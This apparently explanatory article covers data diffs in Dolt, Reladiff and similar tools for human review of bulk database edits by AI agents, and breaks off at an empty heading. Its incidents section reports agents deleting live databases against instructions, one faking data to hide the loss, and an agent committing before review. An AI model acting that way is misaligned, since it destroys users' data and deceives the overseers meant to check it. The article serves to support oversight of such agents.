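# Data diffs for human review of bulk changes proposed by AI agents

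## What a data diff shows and what a reviewer must decide

A data diff is a comparison of two versions of a database table that reports which rows or values differ. Programmers have long reviewed code in a similar way, reading a list of the lines a colleague's change adds and removes before they accept it. DoltHub's *Diff*, part of the manual for the Dolt database, recommends data diffs for finding faults in data. If an import should only have added rows but the diff also lists modified ones, the import probably went wrong.

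Data diffs are now also used to review changes made by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on their own. An agent with write access to a database can alter thousands of rows at once. One precaution is to let the agent write only on a branch, an isolated version of the data. A person then uses the data diff to decide whether to approve the merge, the step that applies the branch's changes to another branch, usually production (the live data that a business runs on). Because of how a diff works, it provides only some of the information needed for that decision.

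### How a diff pairs old rows with new ones

A database table holds one record per row. In a table of customers, each row is a customer, and the columns hold details such as name, city and country. The contents can change in three ways: an insert adds a row, a delete removes one, and an update replaces values in an existing row. A diff tool infers these changes by comparing the table before and after, so it doesn't need a record of the operations.

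A data diff tool has to match old rows with new ones. Most tools do this using the primary key, which is the column or columns that identify a row, often an id number. According to DoltHub's *Primary Key*, each row's primary key must be unique and can't be empty.

SQLite's manual page *sqldiff.exe* describes how its comparison program pairs rows between two databases. The program matches rows that have the same identifier in tables of the same name. If the contents of two matched rows differ, it reports an update. It reports an old row without a match as a delete and a new row without a match as an insert. It omits matched rows with identical content from the output.

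A row-level diff lists every added, deleted or modified row with its old and new values. Dolt, for example, prints the two versions of each modified row one above the other. A summary diff reports counts, rates or rules instead of individual rows. SQLite's program also has an option for this, which prints only how many rows changed in each table.

Pairing old and new values depends on a primary key. DoltHub demonstrates this with two tables that have the same contents, one with a key and one without. The same command changes one value from 2 to 10 in each. For the table with a key, Dolt reports one modified row and gives both values. For the keyless table, it reports one row removed and another added, without linking them. If thousands of customer rows changed in a keyless table, a reviewer would have to match removed rows to added rows by eye to see how any customer's country had changed.

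The key also has to stay the same from one version to the next. Dolt reports a change to a key column as a delete plus an insert. If an agent rebuilt a customers table and gave every customer a new id, the diff would list each one as both deleted and added, even if no name or address had changed. Reusing the old ids in a different order would be worse, because the tool would compare the old customer 17 with whoever now has that id and report the differences between them as an update to one customer.

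Problems with keys can also hide changes. By default, SQLite's program pairs the rows of most tables by an internal row number. Users can choose to pair them by the declared primary key instead, which SQLite calls often the better choice, but the program can then miss differences in rows where part of the key is empty. When it writes its results to a binary file called a changeset, it skips any table without an explicit primary key and gives no error. If the user compares only such tables, the file is empty, and a reviewer could easily conclude that nothing changed.

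### An invented example: 8,000 country codes

A fictitious company has a customers table of 200,000 rows. For years its sign-up form let people type their country as free text, so the country column contains "Deutschland" and "Holland" alongside two-letter codes such as DE and NL. The company tells an agent to turn all the free text into two-letter codes. The agent changes 8,000 rows on a branch.

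Of these changes, 7,600 are correct. Another 360 are for customers in the US state of Georgia who had typed "Georgia" into the field. The agent gave them GE, the code for the country of Georgia, instead of US. The remaining 40 are wrong guesses with no obvious pattern. The agent also missed 150 rows that it should have changed.

| Result | Rows | Example | Appears in the diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right new code | 7,600 | Deutschland → DE | Yes |
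| Systematic error | 360 | Georgia → GE, customer in Atlanta | Yes |
| Scattered errors | 40 | Congo → CG, customer in Kinshasa | Yes |
| Missed rows | 150 | Holland, unchanged | No |
| Rightly left alone | 191,850 | FR, unchanged | No |

The Georgia rows are a systematic error, which is one mistake repeated on every row of some kind. Someone who recognises it once can find the rest with a query and repair them all with one rule. A scattered error is a mistake on a single row that shares no visible pattern with the others. Finding one of the 40 scattered errors does not help with the other 39, and only one changed row in 200 contains one. A missed row should have changed but did not, so it does not appear in the diff.

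Suppose a reviewer reads the whole row-level diff and spends five seconds on each changed row, enough to read the old value, the new value and perhaps the city.

8,000 rows × 5 seconds = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

Reviewing about 8,000 rows at five seconds each takes about 11 hours, and five seconds is not enough to look anything up. At thirty seconds a row, the review takes about 67 hours. Few people will spend even 11 hours on it when they can click "approve", and whether those who did would notice a wrong row is a question for experiments. In practice, reviewers will look at a summary, or at a sample whose size limits what they can expect to catch.

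### The questions behind an approval

A reviewer who approves the merge is vouching that only the intended rows changed, that the new values are right, and that the agent left nothing out.

A diff is most useful for checking whether only the intended rows changed. As long as the key matches rows correctly, every row that differs appears in the diff. In the country example, the reviewer wants to see no inserts, no deletes and 8,000 updates, all of them in the country column and none on a row that already had a proper code. The reviewer can confirm most of that in seconds from a good summary diff. If the agent had also deleted some apparent duplicates or overwritten phone numbers, the counts would show it.

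The reviewer still needs to know roughly what counts to expect. A total of 8,000 is reassuring only if the reviewer already knew roughly how many rows held free text. A diff also covers only what the tool compares. SQLite's diff program, for instance, does not show differences in triggers (commands that run automatically when data changes) or views (stored queries), and no comparison of tables would show an email that the agent sent while making the changes.

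It is harder to judge whether the new values are right, because the diff shows the old and new values but not the correct one. Changing "Georgia" to GE looks like exactly what the company asked for. To see the mistake, the reviewer needs the city, the postcode or some knowledge of where the customers live. DoltHub's examples include every column of a changed row, so "Atlanta" would appear in the same row as GE. A diff that showed only the changed column would omit it.

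More context in a diff helps, but it can't always show whether a change is correct. Suppose two companies have identical tables, in which the same 360 customers typed "Georgia" and left the rest of the address blank. One company's customers live in Atlanta and the other's live in Tbilisi. If the agent makes the same changes in both tables, the diffs will be identical, even though the changes are right for one company and wrong for the other. A reviewer who has only the diff can't tell whether the changes are right.

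A reviewer can recognise some wrong values from the diff alone. If "Austrlia" becomes AT, anyone who knows that AT is Austria can reject the change on sight. The error is harder to spot when "Congo" becomes CG, because CG is the Republic of the Congo, and a customer in Kinshasa lives in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose code is CD. About one changed row in 22 is a Georgia row, so a reviewer who reads a few dozen rows will probably see one, but may not recognise that it is wrong. The same sensible-looking change may well seem more trustworthy in 360 rows than in one.

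A row-level diff does not show rows that the agent should have changed but missed. The 150 missed rows are the same before and after, so the tool finds no difference and prints nothing. A reviewer who spends 11 hours reading all 8,000 changed rows will see none of the 150. To find them by reading, the reviewer would also have to go through the 192,000 unchanged rows, which would add about 267 hours at five seconds per row.

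A query on the table itself works much better. The reviewer can select every row on the branch whose country is not on the official list of codes, which quickly returns any missed row that still holds free text. This check can also miss errors. It accepts all 360 Georgia rows because GE is a real code, and it would accept the row of a customer from Georgia who had typed "GA" at sign-up, because GA is the code for Gabon.

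### What public incidents show

The best-known database accidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 were deletions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit when it wiped a live database of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that the agent did this during a freeze on all changes, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also fabricated data to cover up the error, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Lemkin later recovered the deleted data.

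In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a single call to the hosting provider that took nine seconds and involved no confirmation step. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the company had its data back two days after the incident. Nobody approved the deletion at Replit or PocketOS, so neither case shows how well people review a change.

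The loss of the DataTalks.Club database in February 2026 comes closer, because a person saw the proposed action before it ran. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site's online courses, was using an agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Grigorev recalls in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent proposed running "terraform destroy" to clear away some duplicates. Grigorev saw the command and the reason for it, but no data diff, and let it go ahead because it "looked logical". But the agent had unpacked an older file that listed the production systems, and the command removed those, including a database in which one table had 1,943,200 rows. The hosting company restored the database 24 hours later.

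Earlier that evening, Grigorev had spotted a problem in a list of changes. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that Terraform's plan listed a hundred resources to create, where five or six would have been normal, and that the number immediately looked wrong. By then the agent was already applying the plan, because he had switched off its permission prompts. This is a single anecdote about infrastructure, but it fits the point about counts. They help a reviewer who knows what to expect catch a gross mistake, provided that the change waits for the reviewer's approval.

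In another deletion, in July 2026, a coding agent dropped all 22 tables of a developer's live database, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. The agent had run a command that compares database structures, which is itself a kind of diff. The command needs a disposable database to work in, but the agent had given it the address of the live one.

News coverage probably exaggerates the share of deletions, since people notice an empty database within minutes, while a few hundred wrong country codes can go unnoticed for months. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) provide a broader count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera. They collected 7,246 public incident records, sorted them with a language model and then by hand, and found 137 cases of real-world damage. Of these, 65 were deletions or destroyed code, and 23 were what they call silent integrity failures,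 such as fabricated records or corrupted data that makes later queries return wrong results. The second group is closest to the country-code example, but the published categories do not distinguish changes that a person had approved.

There seems to be no public account of the case most relevant to data diffs, where a person reviews a diff of an agent's changes, approves it, and wrong values reach production. Such cases may well have gone unpublished or unnoticed. A near miss with code suggests how one might happen. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit describes AI-written code that looked perfectly valid but rested on false assumptions about the system around it. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the production database.

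The nearest documented parallel is also a deletion, though it involved no AI. On 5 April 2022 a script at the software company Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, when it should have removed only one app from them. Colleagues had reviewed the script beforehand, but according to Atlassian they focused on which function it called and how. They did not check the ids in the script, which belonged to whole sites. The function accepted both site and app ids and gave no warning about which it was going to delete.

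## How Dolt reports changed rows from its own history

Dolt is a SQL database that keeps a history of its tables the way Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, keeps a history of files. A user can save the state of every table as a commit, start a branch from any commit, compare two commits and merge one branch into another. DoltHub, which develops Dolt, promotes it as a database for AI agents. Dolt stores the old versions itself, so nobody has to copy a table before the agent starts work. Comparing tables in two separate databases requires other methods, such as checksums.

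### How Dolt finds the changed rows

A program could find every difference by reading both versions of a table in full, but this is slow for large tables. Dolt avoids most of the reading by storing each table in a prolly tree, short for "probabilistic B-tree". DoltHub's *Prolly Trees* explains how Dolt builds one:

1. Dolt sorts the rows by primary key.
2. It cuts the sorted list into chunks of about 4 kilobytes. To decide where to cut, it runs each key through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same input. If the number falls below a threshold, the chunk ends there. The threshold depends on the size of the chunk so far, which keeps most chunks close to the average.
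3. It hashes the contents of each chunk. Two chunks with the same contents get the same hash.
4. It makes a shorter list with one entry per chunk, consisting of the chunk's highest key and its hash. It then cuts and hashes this list in the same way, and repeats the process until only one chunk is left. The hash of that last chunk is the root hash.

If an agent changes one customer's country, the chunk that holds the row gets a new hash. The chunk above contains that hash, so its hash changes too, and so on up to the root. Both versions share the rest of the tree.

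To compute a diff, Dolt first compares the two root hashes. If they match, the tables are identical and Dolt stops. If not, Dolt compares the entries one level down. It skips every entry whose hash is unchanged, along with all the rows beneath it, and follows the others down until it reaches the rows that differ.

Dolt's comparison only works if tables with the same rows always produce the same tree. They do, because Dolt chooses where to split a table based on its contents, not the order of the edits. So if an agent overwrites 500 phone numbers and then restores them, the diff is empty. Dolt's tree builds on the B-tree, but an ordinary B-tree can take different shapes for the same rows, so comparing two of them means reading both in full.

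According to DoltHub, the time a diff takes depends on the size of the differences and not on the size of the table. How much reading this saves depends on where the changes are. Suppose each row in the country-code example takes about 100 bytes, so that a chunk holds 40 rows and the 200,000 customers fill 5,000 chunks. The agent changed 4% of the rows. If those rows are scattered at random, the share of chunks with at least one changed row is:

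1 − 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 80%

Dolt would therefore read most of this table, but the table is small enough for that to be quick. In a table of 26 million rows, the same 8,000 changes would affect little more than 1% of the chunks. Shortening "Deutschland" to "DE" can also move a cut, which gives neighbouring chunks new hashes even though their rows are the same. Dolt then has to read those rows to check whether they changed. DoltHub's *Leveraging Prolly Trees for Efficient Table Merging* (2025) describes this complication for merges.

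### What a reviewer can ask for

Suppose the agent made its 8,000 changes on a branch called "agent", and the live data is on "main". The reviewer can start by asking which tables changed, using one of the functions in DoltHub's *Dolt SQL Functions*:

```sql
SELECT * FROM DOLT_DIFF_SUMMARY('main...agent');
```

The output has one line per changed table, showing whether the table's data, structure or both changed. Here it lists only the customers table, whose data changed but whose structure did not. That rules out stray edits to the orders table, but it doesn't show how many customers changed.

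The three dots make Dolt compare the agent's branch with the point where it split from main, which is also what Dolt's pull requests show. With two dots, Dolt compares the branch with main as it is now. If main has gained 300 customers since the split, the two-dot diff lists them as deletions that the agent didn't make.

Next come the counts:

```sql
SELECT rows_added, rows_deleted, rows_modified, cells_modified
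FROM DOLT_DIFF_STAT('main...agent', 'customers');
```

This returns 0, 0, 8,000 and 8,000. A cell is a single value in a single row. Every modified row has at least one modified cell, so the equal counts of modified rows and cells mean that the agent changed exactly one value in each of those rows. The output doesn't show which column each value was in, so it would be the same if the agent had overwritten 8,000 phone numbers instead.

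For the values themselves, the reviewer needs DOLT_DIFF. It returns one line for every changed row, with the old and new version of each column side by side (from_country and to_country, for example). The result is itself a table, so the reviewer can filter and count it:

```sql
SELECT from_country, to_country, COUNT(*) AS n
FROM DOLT_DIFF('main...agent', 'customers')
GROUP BY from_country, to_country
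ORDER BY n DESC;
```

This query produces a transition table, a list of each pair of old and new values with the number of rows that made that change. Part of it might look like this:

| from_country | to_country | n |
|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | DE | 1,420 |
| Georgia | GE | 360 |
| Congo | CG | 9 |

The 8,000 rows shrink to perhaps a few hundred pairs, and a pair such as "Austrlia" and AT stands out. An overwritten phone number would stand out too, as a pair with the same country on both sides. But the transition table leaves out the city, so it can't separate right from wrong in the Georgia and Congo pairs. For that, the reviewer has to go back to the rows:

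```sql
SELECT to_id, to_country, to_city
FROM DOLT_DIFF('main...agent', 'customers')
WHERE from_country IN ('Georgia', 'Congo');
```

This returns 369 rows, most with cities such as Atlanta and Savannah. It exposes the systematic error, but only to a reviewer who already suspected that "Georgia" was ambiguous.

Sometimes the evidence is in another table, such as one with shipping addresses, but the documentation says that users can't currently join DOLT_DIFF to other tables. DoltHub's *Dolt System Tables* describes dolt_commit_diff_customers, which also compares two commits and has fewer restrictions. The dolt_diff_customers table instead lists every change from one commit to the next, so a row that the agent edited in ten commits appears ten times. This helps reviewers trace how the agent arrived at a value, but a reviewer who expects 8,000 rows could misread the total.

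The command line has its own version of the diff, with options that DoltHub's *Commands* sets out. A reviewer can restrict it to added, modified or deleted rows, apply a condition to old or new values, or stop after a given number of rows:

```
dolt diff --skinny --where "from_country = 'Georgia'" main...agent customers
```

The limit option can mislead because it prints the first rows of the diff. Dolt stores rows in key order, so these are probably the rows with the lowest ids. In many companies those would be the oldest customers, so the first 50 rows are not a random sample.

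The skinny option prints only the key and the columns that changed. DoltHub's *Focused Diffs* (2025) presents it as a way to spare reviewers from scrolling through dozens of columns in a wide table to find the one that changed. In the Georgia rows, however, the city did not change, so the command above hides the one column that shows the mistake. A reviewer who knows that the city matters can include it by adding `--include-cols=city`.

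Dolt can also write the diff as a SQL patch, a list of commands that would turn the old table into the new one. One line of it would be:

```sql
UPDATE `customers` SET `country`='GE' WHERE `id`=4117;
```

A patch is useful for making the same change in another database. It is a poor basis for review because it leaves out the city and the old value, so a reviewer can't see that customer 4117 had typed "Georgia".

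None of these outputs include the 150 missed rows, but Dolt can store the check against the official list of codes as a test, which is a query with an expected result. If the company keeps those codes in a table called country_codes, the reviewer can add this test:

```sql
INSERT INTO dolt_tests VALUES ('valid_country', 'customers',
  'SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
   WHERE country NOT IN (SELECT code FROM country_codes)',
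  'expected_single_value', '==', '0');
```

The test fails on the agent's branch because some rows still contain free text such as "Holland". DoltHub's *Improving Agentic Data Collection* (2025) describes using similar tests to check for gaps in a database of cocktails an agent had collected from the web. The most common faults were cocktails without recipes and recipes without ingredients. These gaps are hard to spot in a diff because a recipe the agent never added has no row to display.

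### From the agent's branch to the merge

DoltHub's *Agentic Systems Need Version Control* follows a change in a small shopping-list app from request to merge. The user asks an agent for pancake ingredients. The agent reads the user's list, creates its own branch, adds the items there and commits them. The app then runs DOLT_DIFF and displays seven new rows: flour, milk, baking powder, sugar, salt, butter and vanilla extract. When the user clicks "Accept Changes", the app merges the agent's branch into the user's.

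In a company, the agent would more likely open a pull request, which lets others review the changes on one branch before merging them into another. DoltHub (2025) built a sample helpdesk that works this way. Agents work on support tickets in separate branches, and an administrator reviews and merges the results.

In the country-code example, the reviewer would read the diff in the pull request, run the tests and then check for conflicts, where the agent and someone else made incompatible changes to the same data. For instance, a support worker may have corrected a customer's country on main in the meantime. Dolt can preview the merge and count the conflicts without changing anything. A count of zero doesn't mean the values are right, because the incorrect Georgia rows would merge without a conflict. If someone notices the error afterwards, Dolt can restore the earlier state of the table,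 but that won't bring back parcels already shipped to the wrong country.

Reviewers who don't want to write queries can use the Dolt Workbench, DoltHub's graphical interface. It marks modified rows in yellow and new rows in green, according to DoltHub's *See What Changed in the Dolt Workbench* (2025). Users have to open a separate diff view to see the previous values. DoltHub's *Safe Agent Writes in Workbench Demo* presents this view as the only one that displays diffs instantly even on tables of 26 million rows, a figure that refers to the size of the table, not the number of changed rows. An instant display saves the reviewer some waiting, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to read 8,000 changed rows.

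The Workbench has also had a built-in agent since early 2026. It shows its changes and waits for the user to confirm them before committing, which, according to DoltHub's *Cursor for SQL* (2026), "makes it impossible for the agent to break your database". This claim is too strong, because a user can confirm a bad change. The software also has to enforce the wait, as DoltHub's earlier trials show. In DoltHub's *Agentic Schema Design*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code committed changes before the author had reviewed them and had to be told to undo the commit. In another demonstration, DoltHub (2025) found that Claude Code was unsure which branch it was writing to. Dolt's per-branch permissions are a firmer safeguard than an instruction to the agent.

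The schema trial also revealed a gap in the diff. The author asked Claude Code to change the numeric ids in two tables to a different type. For the employees table, Dolt showed the schema change and then a notice that it was "skipping data diff" because the primary keys no longer matched. The author thought the change looked good. This did no harm because the author only added test data later, but someone reviewing the same change to a table of 200,000 customers would have had no row-level diff.

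### Git4Data and the speed of a diff

Other databases can produce a diff without reading whole tables. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add branches, diffs and merges to MatrixOne. Most of them work at MatrixOrigin, which makes the database. MatrixOne never overwrites stored data. It writes new and changed rows to new files and records deletions separately, so a version of a table is essentially a list of files. To compare two branches, it reads only the files written since they split, pairs the rows by primary key and discards changes that are identical on both branches.

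The test of the diff changed random rows in a 100 GB benchmark table and compared the result with the original. As a baseline, it also ran an ordinary SQL query that finds the same differences by reading both versions in full.

| Rows changed | Git4Data, with key | Git4Data, no key | Plain SQL, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 s | 0.85 s | 316 s |
| 10,000 | 0.38 s | 22.50 s | 418 s |
| 100,000 | 1.73 s | 9.04 s | 429 s |
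| 1,000,000 | 3.27 s | 60.19 s | 432 s |

With a primary key, finding a thousand times as many changes took only about 17 times as long. Plain SQL took five to seven minutes no matter how little had changed. For a single approval, even seven minutes is short compared with the 11 hours it would take to read 8,000 rows. Speed matters more when a reviewer asks a dozen follow-up questions about the same change, or when many agents each propose their own version.

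Gou and colleagues also say that Git4Data is much faster than Dolt because Dolt "materializes and compares table contents", which makes each branch operation take longer on a larger table. DoltHub says the opposite about its own diff. In the experiment behind the comparison, five agents at a time created branches of a database with about 47 million rows, ran queries on them, and merged or discarded the results. Git4Data finished between 8 and 18 times faster. In the data-cleaning workflow, the closest to the country-code example, Git4Data took about 59 seconds and Dolt took 1,084. The experiment timed only whole workflows, so the delay could have come from any of the steps, and the results can't show which account of Dolt's diff is right.

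Slow reads are a more likely cause than slow diffs. The workflows come from a benchmark by researchers at Columbia University, and *BranchBench* (2026) reports their own results for Dolt. Dolt's branch operations were almost instant, which is hard to reconcile with Gou and colleagues' explanation. But ordinary reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. DoltHub accepts in its *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) that Dolt underperformed on two queries, one of which reads a range of 100 rows. No published test seems to compare the speed of Dolt and Git4Data diffs on the same table.

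### Responsibility as quality control

DoltHub also gives a reason for having a person approve the merge. In the article about the shopping-list app, DoltHub points out that if a programmer releases an agent's code without reviewing it and the code breaks production, the mistake belongs to the programmer. Pressing "Approve" likewise "offloads the blame from the agent to the human", and DoltHub says this transfer works as quality assurance. DoltHub seems to assume, without saying so, that people who expect the blame will check more carefully and that careful checking finds the errors.

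The first half of that step is plausible. The second depends on whether the reviewer can find the error. If the agent had deleted 500 customers, anyone who ran DOLT_DIFF_STAT would know within seconds, so giving reviewers a reason to run it would help a lot. The Georgia error takes more skill to find, but a reviewer who checks the cities carefully can find it. No reviewer, however careful, can find the 150 missed rows in the diff, or tell whether the Georgia rows are right if the addresses are blank.

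The pancake example has the same problem. The author looked at the seven ingredients and wrote that they seemed reasonable, but most pancake recipes also call for eggs, which weren't among the seven. Perhaps eggs were already on the list, in which case the agent was right not to add them. Because the diff omits unchanged rows, even a user with only seven rows to check would have to open the full list to find out.

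A better argument for DoltHub's position is that a reviewer who will take the blame can refuse to approve changes until the evidence improves. They could insist on a diff that includes the city, a test for leftover free text, or a written rule for each ambiguous name, and the agent's work might then improve before anyone approves it. But this requires a reviewer with the time and authority to refuse. Otherwise, the reviewer takes the blame for errors they had no realistic way of finding, and the wrong values still reach production. DoltHub gives no figures on whether reviewers who take the blame catch more errors.

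## How data-diff and Reladiff find changed rows with checksums

Unlike Dolt, most databases don't keep old versions of their tables. If an agent works on a copy of an ordinary PostgreSQL or MySQL table, the reviewer has two tables but no record of the changes between them. data-diff and Reladiff are free command-line tools that compare such copies, even across different database systems. Datafold, which sells software for checking data, released data-diff in 2022, mainly to check replication, where a program keeps copying rows from one database to another and sometimes loses a few. Reladiff is a fork of data-diff, a separate project that builds on the same code.

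data-diff hashes parts of each table and downloads only the parts whose hashes don't match. In its launch announcement, Datafold described the drawbacks of two simpler methods. Comparing a single hash of each whole table gives the same result for one wrong value among a billion rows as for two tables with nothing in common. Comparing every row finds each difference but requires sending all the data across the network.

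### The search step by step

Reladiff's *Technical explanation* describes the method, and Reladiff's *Python API Reference* gives the default settings:

1. The tool asks both databases for the lowest and highest primary key. It divides that range into equal segments, 32 by default.
2. It sends each database a query for each segment. The database hashes the compared values of every row, turns part of each hash into a number and adds up the numbers. It returns only this sum, the checksum, and the number of rows.
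3. If the checksum and the row count are the same in both databases, the tool treats the segment as identical and discards it.
4. If they differ and the segment is above a threshold, 16,384 rows by default, the tool splits the segment again and goes back to step 2.
5. If they differ and the segment is below the threshold, the tool downloads its rows from both databases and compares them one by one.

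The database can read rows in any order, because the order doesn't affect the sum of their hashes. A changed row could in theory leave the sum unchanged, but the query in Reladiff's documentation keeps 60 bits of each hash, so the chance of this for a single changed row is about one in 10¹⁸. Rounding is more likely to cause missed differences. Two database systems may store the same time with different precision, so Reladiff rounds timestamps to the coarser precision and can't detect smaller differences.

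Dolt also skips the parts of a table whose hashes match, but it already stores those hashes. data-diff and Reladiff need each database to read every row at least once to compute their checksums.

### One missing row among 25 million

The documentation for an early version of data-diff includes the log of a comparison between two PostgreSQL tables of 25 million rows. The second table is missing one row, whose id is 12,500,048. To keep the log short, Datafold set the tool to divide the data into 6 segments at each split and to download any differing segment with fewer than 100,000 rows.

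| Round | Segments compared | Rows per segment | Segments that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4,166,682 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 694,447 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 115,741 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 19,290 | 1 |

The differing segment in round 3 was still slightly above the threshold, so the tool split it once more. In total, each database computed 24 checksums, and the tool downloaded about 19,290 rows from each table, or 0.08% of the data. The log covers 19 seconds, mostly spent on the six large segments of round 1, because the databases read all 25 million rows in that round.

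With the default settings, three rounds would shrink the segments to about 781,000 rows, then 24,000, then 763, so the tool would download only those 763 rows from each table. Reladiff's developers report comparing 25 million rows in under 10 seconds and a billion in about five minutes, but only when the tables have no differences.

### Thousands of changes across the table

An agent's bulk change looks very different from one lost row. Suppose 8,000 of the 25 million rows have changed, scattered at random. More than 99.9% of the table is still identical, which sounds like a good case for checksums. But with Datafold's settings, four rounds of splitting produce 6⁴ = 1,296 segments, and the share of them with at least one changed row is:

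1 − (1 − 1/1,296)⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The tool can discard almost no segments, so it splits nearly all of them in every round. Each database therefore reads the whole table four times and then sends nearly all of it.

| | One missing row | 8,000 scattered changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums per database | 24 | 1,554 |
| Rows downloaded from each table | 19,290 | about 24.9 million |

The default settings reduce the download but require many more checksums. After three rounds there are 32,768 segments of about 763 rows each, and about 22% of them contain a change. The tool would compute nearly 34,000 checksums in each database and then download 5.4 million rows from each table.

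Datafold acknowledged in its launch announcement that the method is slower than comparing every row when there are many changes. SYNQ, which sells a tool that uses the same method, advises users in *How comparison works* to stop a search that runs for minutes, use a grouped summary to find the part of the table that differs, and search only there. Reladiff's developers recommend a higher threshold for tables with many changes, so that the tool stops splitting and starts downloading sooner.

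The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If the agent had edited 8,000 customers with consecutive ids, such as everyone who signed up in one month, the changes would fit into one or two of the final segments, and the search would take little more work than it did for the single missing row. Correcting free-text countries is closer to the scattered case, since customers could have typed "Deutschland" in any year.

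In the 200,000-row customers table, the default 32 segments hold 6,250 rows each, and about 250 of the 8,000 changes would fall in each segment. The tool would compute 32 checksums in each database, find that none match and download both tables in full, which hardly matters for tables this small. Datafold has since removed the checksum method from its commercial product, which now reads the data into one place and compares it there. In *Data Diff gets faster and simpler*, Carchedi (2025) says this works efficiently up to 10 million rows and that customers can filter or sample larger tables. Carchedi gives simplicity and support for more kinds of data as the reasons for the change, but publishes no timings.

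Checksums are still useful for checking tables that an agent should not have changed. If the agent's task concerned only customers, a reviewer can compare the orders table before and after and expect every segment to match. SYNQ notes that a single scan on each side is enough to confirm that a table of 500 million rows is unchanged. The reviewer can also check the customers table this way by comparing every column except country. An empty result shows that the agent did not add or delete customers or change any phone numbers.

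### Comparing two tables in the same database

For the column that did change, there is a better method if both tables are in one database. The tool can then use an outer join, a query that pairs the rows of two tables by key and also keeps the rows that have no partner. In a small example it works like this:

| id | Country before | Country after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deutschland | DE | Update |
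| 18 | FR | FR | No difference |
| 19 | NL | (no row) | Delete |
| 20 | (no row) | IT | Insert |

The database does all the matching, so the tool doesn't have to search for changed rows or download unchanged ones. Whether the changes are scattered or clustered also makes little difference. In Gou and colleagues' test of Git4Data, the plain SQL baseline took five to seven minutes however many rows had changed, which gives an idea of how long this approach takes.

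Datafold added this mode in December 2022. Its announcement, in Product Hunt's *data-diff*, promised much faster comparisons within one database, "especially when there are a lot of differences between the tables". That describes an agent's bulk change well, and a company can easily arrange for both tables to be in the same place. Before the agent starts, the company makes two copies of the customers table. It leaves one untouched, as customers_before, and lets the agent edit the other, customers_agent. The reviewer then runs:

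```
reladiff postgresql:///shop customers_before customers_agent \
  -k id -c country -c city
```

Reladiff chooses the join automatically when both tables are in one database. The join needs keys that are unique and never empty. If the database doesn't already enforce uniqueness, Reladiff checks it with a query that can be very slow. A copied table can easily lack a uniqueness constraint, because PostgreSQL's usual command for copying a table, CREATE TABLE AS, doesn't copy the primary key.

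The untouched copy also makes up for some of the missing history. Comparing the agent's table with the live one instead would list newly signed-up customers as deletions, as Dolt's two-dot diff does. Reladiff's `--min-age` option ignores recently updated rows. The *User guide* recommends it for when replication lags, but here it could also hide the agent's latest edits.

### What the reviewer sees

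Both tools print one line for each version of a differing row. A minus marks a row from the first table and a plus marks a row from the second, so an update takes two lines:

```
- (4117, Georgia, Atlanta)
+ (4117, GE, Atlanta)
```

The 8,000 updates therefore fill 16,000 lines. xDiff, an early prototype of data-diff, counted a single updated row as "2 different rows". The meaning of the signs has also varied. In the 25-million-row example, data-diff printed a plus for the row missing from the second table, which should get a minus according to Reladiff's documentation. A reviewer who uses an old version or enters the tables in the wrong order could mistake deletions for additions.

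The `--stats` option replaces the lines with statistics such as the percentage of rows that differ. For the country codes, that would be 4%, which is useful to a reviewer who expected about 8,000 changes, but the percentage would be the same if all 8,000 new codes were wrong. Writing for Datafold in *The Lowdown*, Furuichi (2023) explained that data-diff gave a high-level overview, while the company's paid product displayed individual values visually.

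Neither form of output groups similar changes. The 360 Georgia rows are spread through the 16,000 lines in order of id, and nothing shows that they all follow one rule. Another command-line diff tool, sq, stops after a set number of differences because its developers thought users had "probably got the idea" after about 500. Such a limit is reasonable for a systematic error if the reader recognises it. But the first 500 changed rows would contain only two or three of the 40 scattered errors, if those are spread evenly.

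With both tables in one database, the reviewer can do the grouping in SQL:

```sql
SELECT b.country AS old_country, a.country AS new_country, COUNT(*) AS n
FROM customers_before b
JOIN customers_agent a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE b.country IS DISTINCT FROM a.country
GROUP BY b.country, a.country
ORDER BY n DESC;
```

This produces the same transition table as Dolt's diff function, and the reviewer can join it to other tables, such as one with shipping addresses. Reladiff can also save its diff as a new table for later queries. By default, though, it uses one thread and writes at most 1,000 rows per thread. A reviewer who saved the country diff without raising that limit could find only 1,000 of the 8,000 changes and conclude that the agent had made far fewer changes than it did.

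The choice of columns poses a more serious risk. Reladiff always compares the key, but the user has to name any other columns. If the reviewer had left out `-c country -c city`, the tool would have compared only the ids, which are the same in both tables, and reported no differences despite 8,000 changed countries. With only `-c country`, it would have found every change but left out the city, as Dolt's skinny option does.

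Comparing fewer columns is faster, and the documentation for both tools suggests that users who trust their updated_at column, which records when a row last changed, can compare only that column and the key. This makes sense for replication, where the source database sets the time and the copy should have the same one. It is a weaker check on an agent's changes because PostgreSQL updates such a column automatically only if someone has set up a trigger. Without one, an agent could change the country in a row and leave the old time in place, and the comparison would miss the change.

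The diff also doesn't show why a value changed. It has no commit message or pull request, so a reviewer who wants to know what rule the agent applied to "Georgia" has to get it from the agent or its code. The 150 missed rows don't appear in the diff under any settings.

### From Datafold's release to the forks

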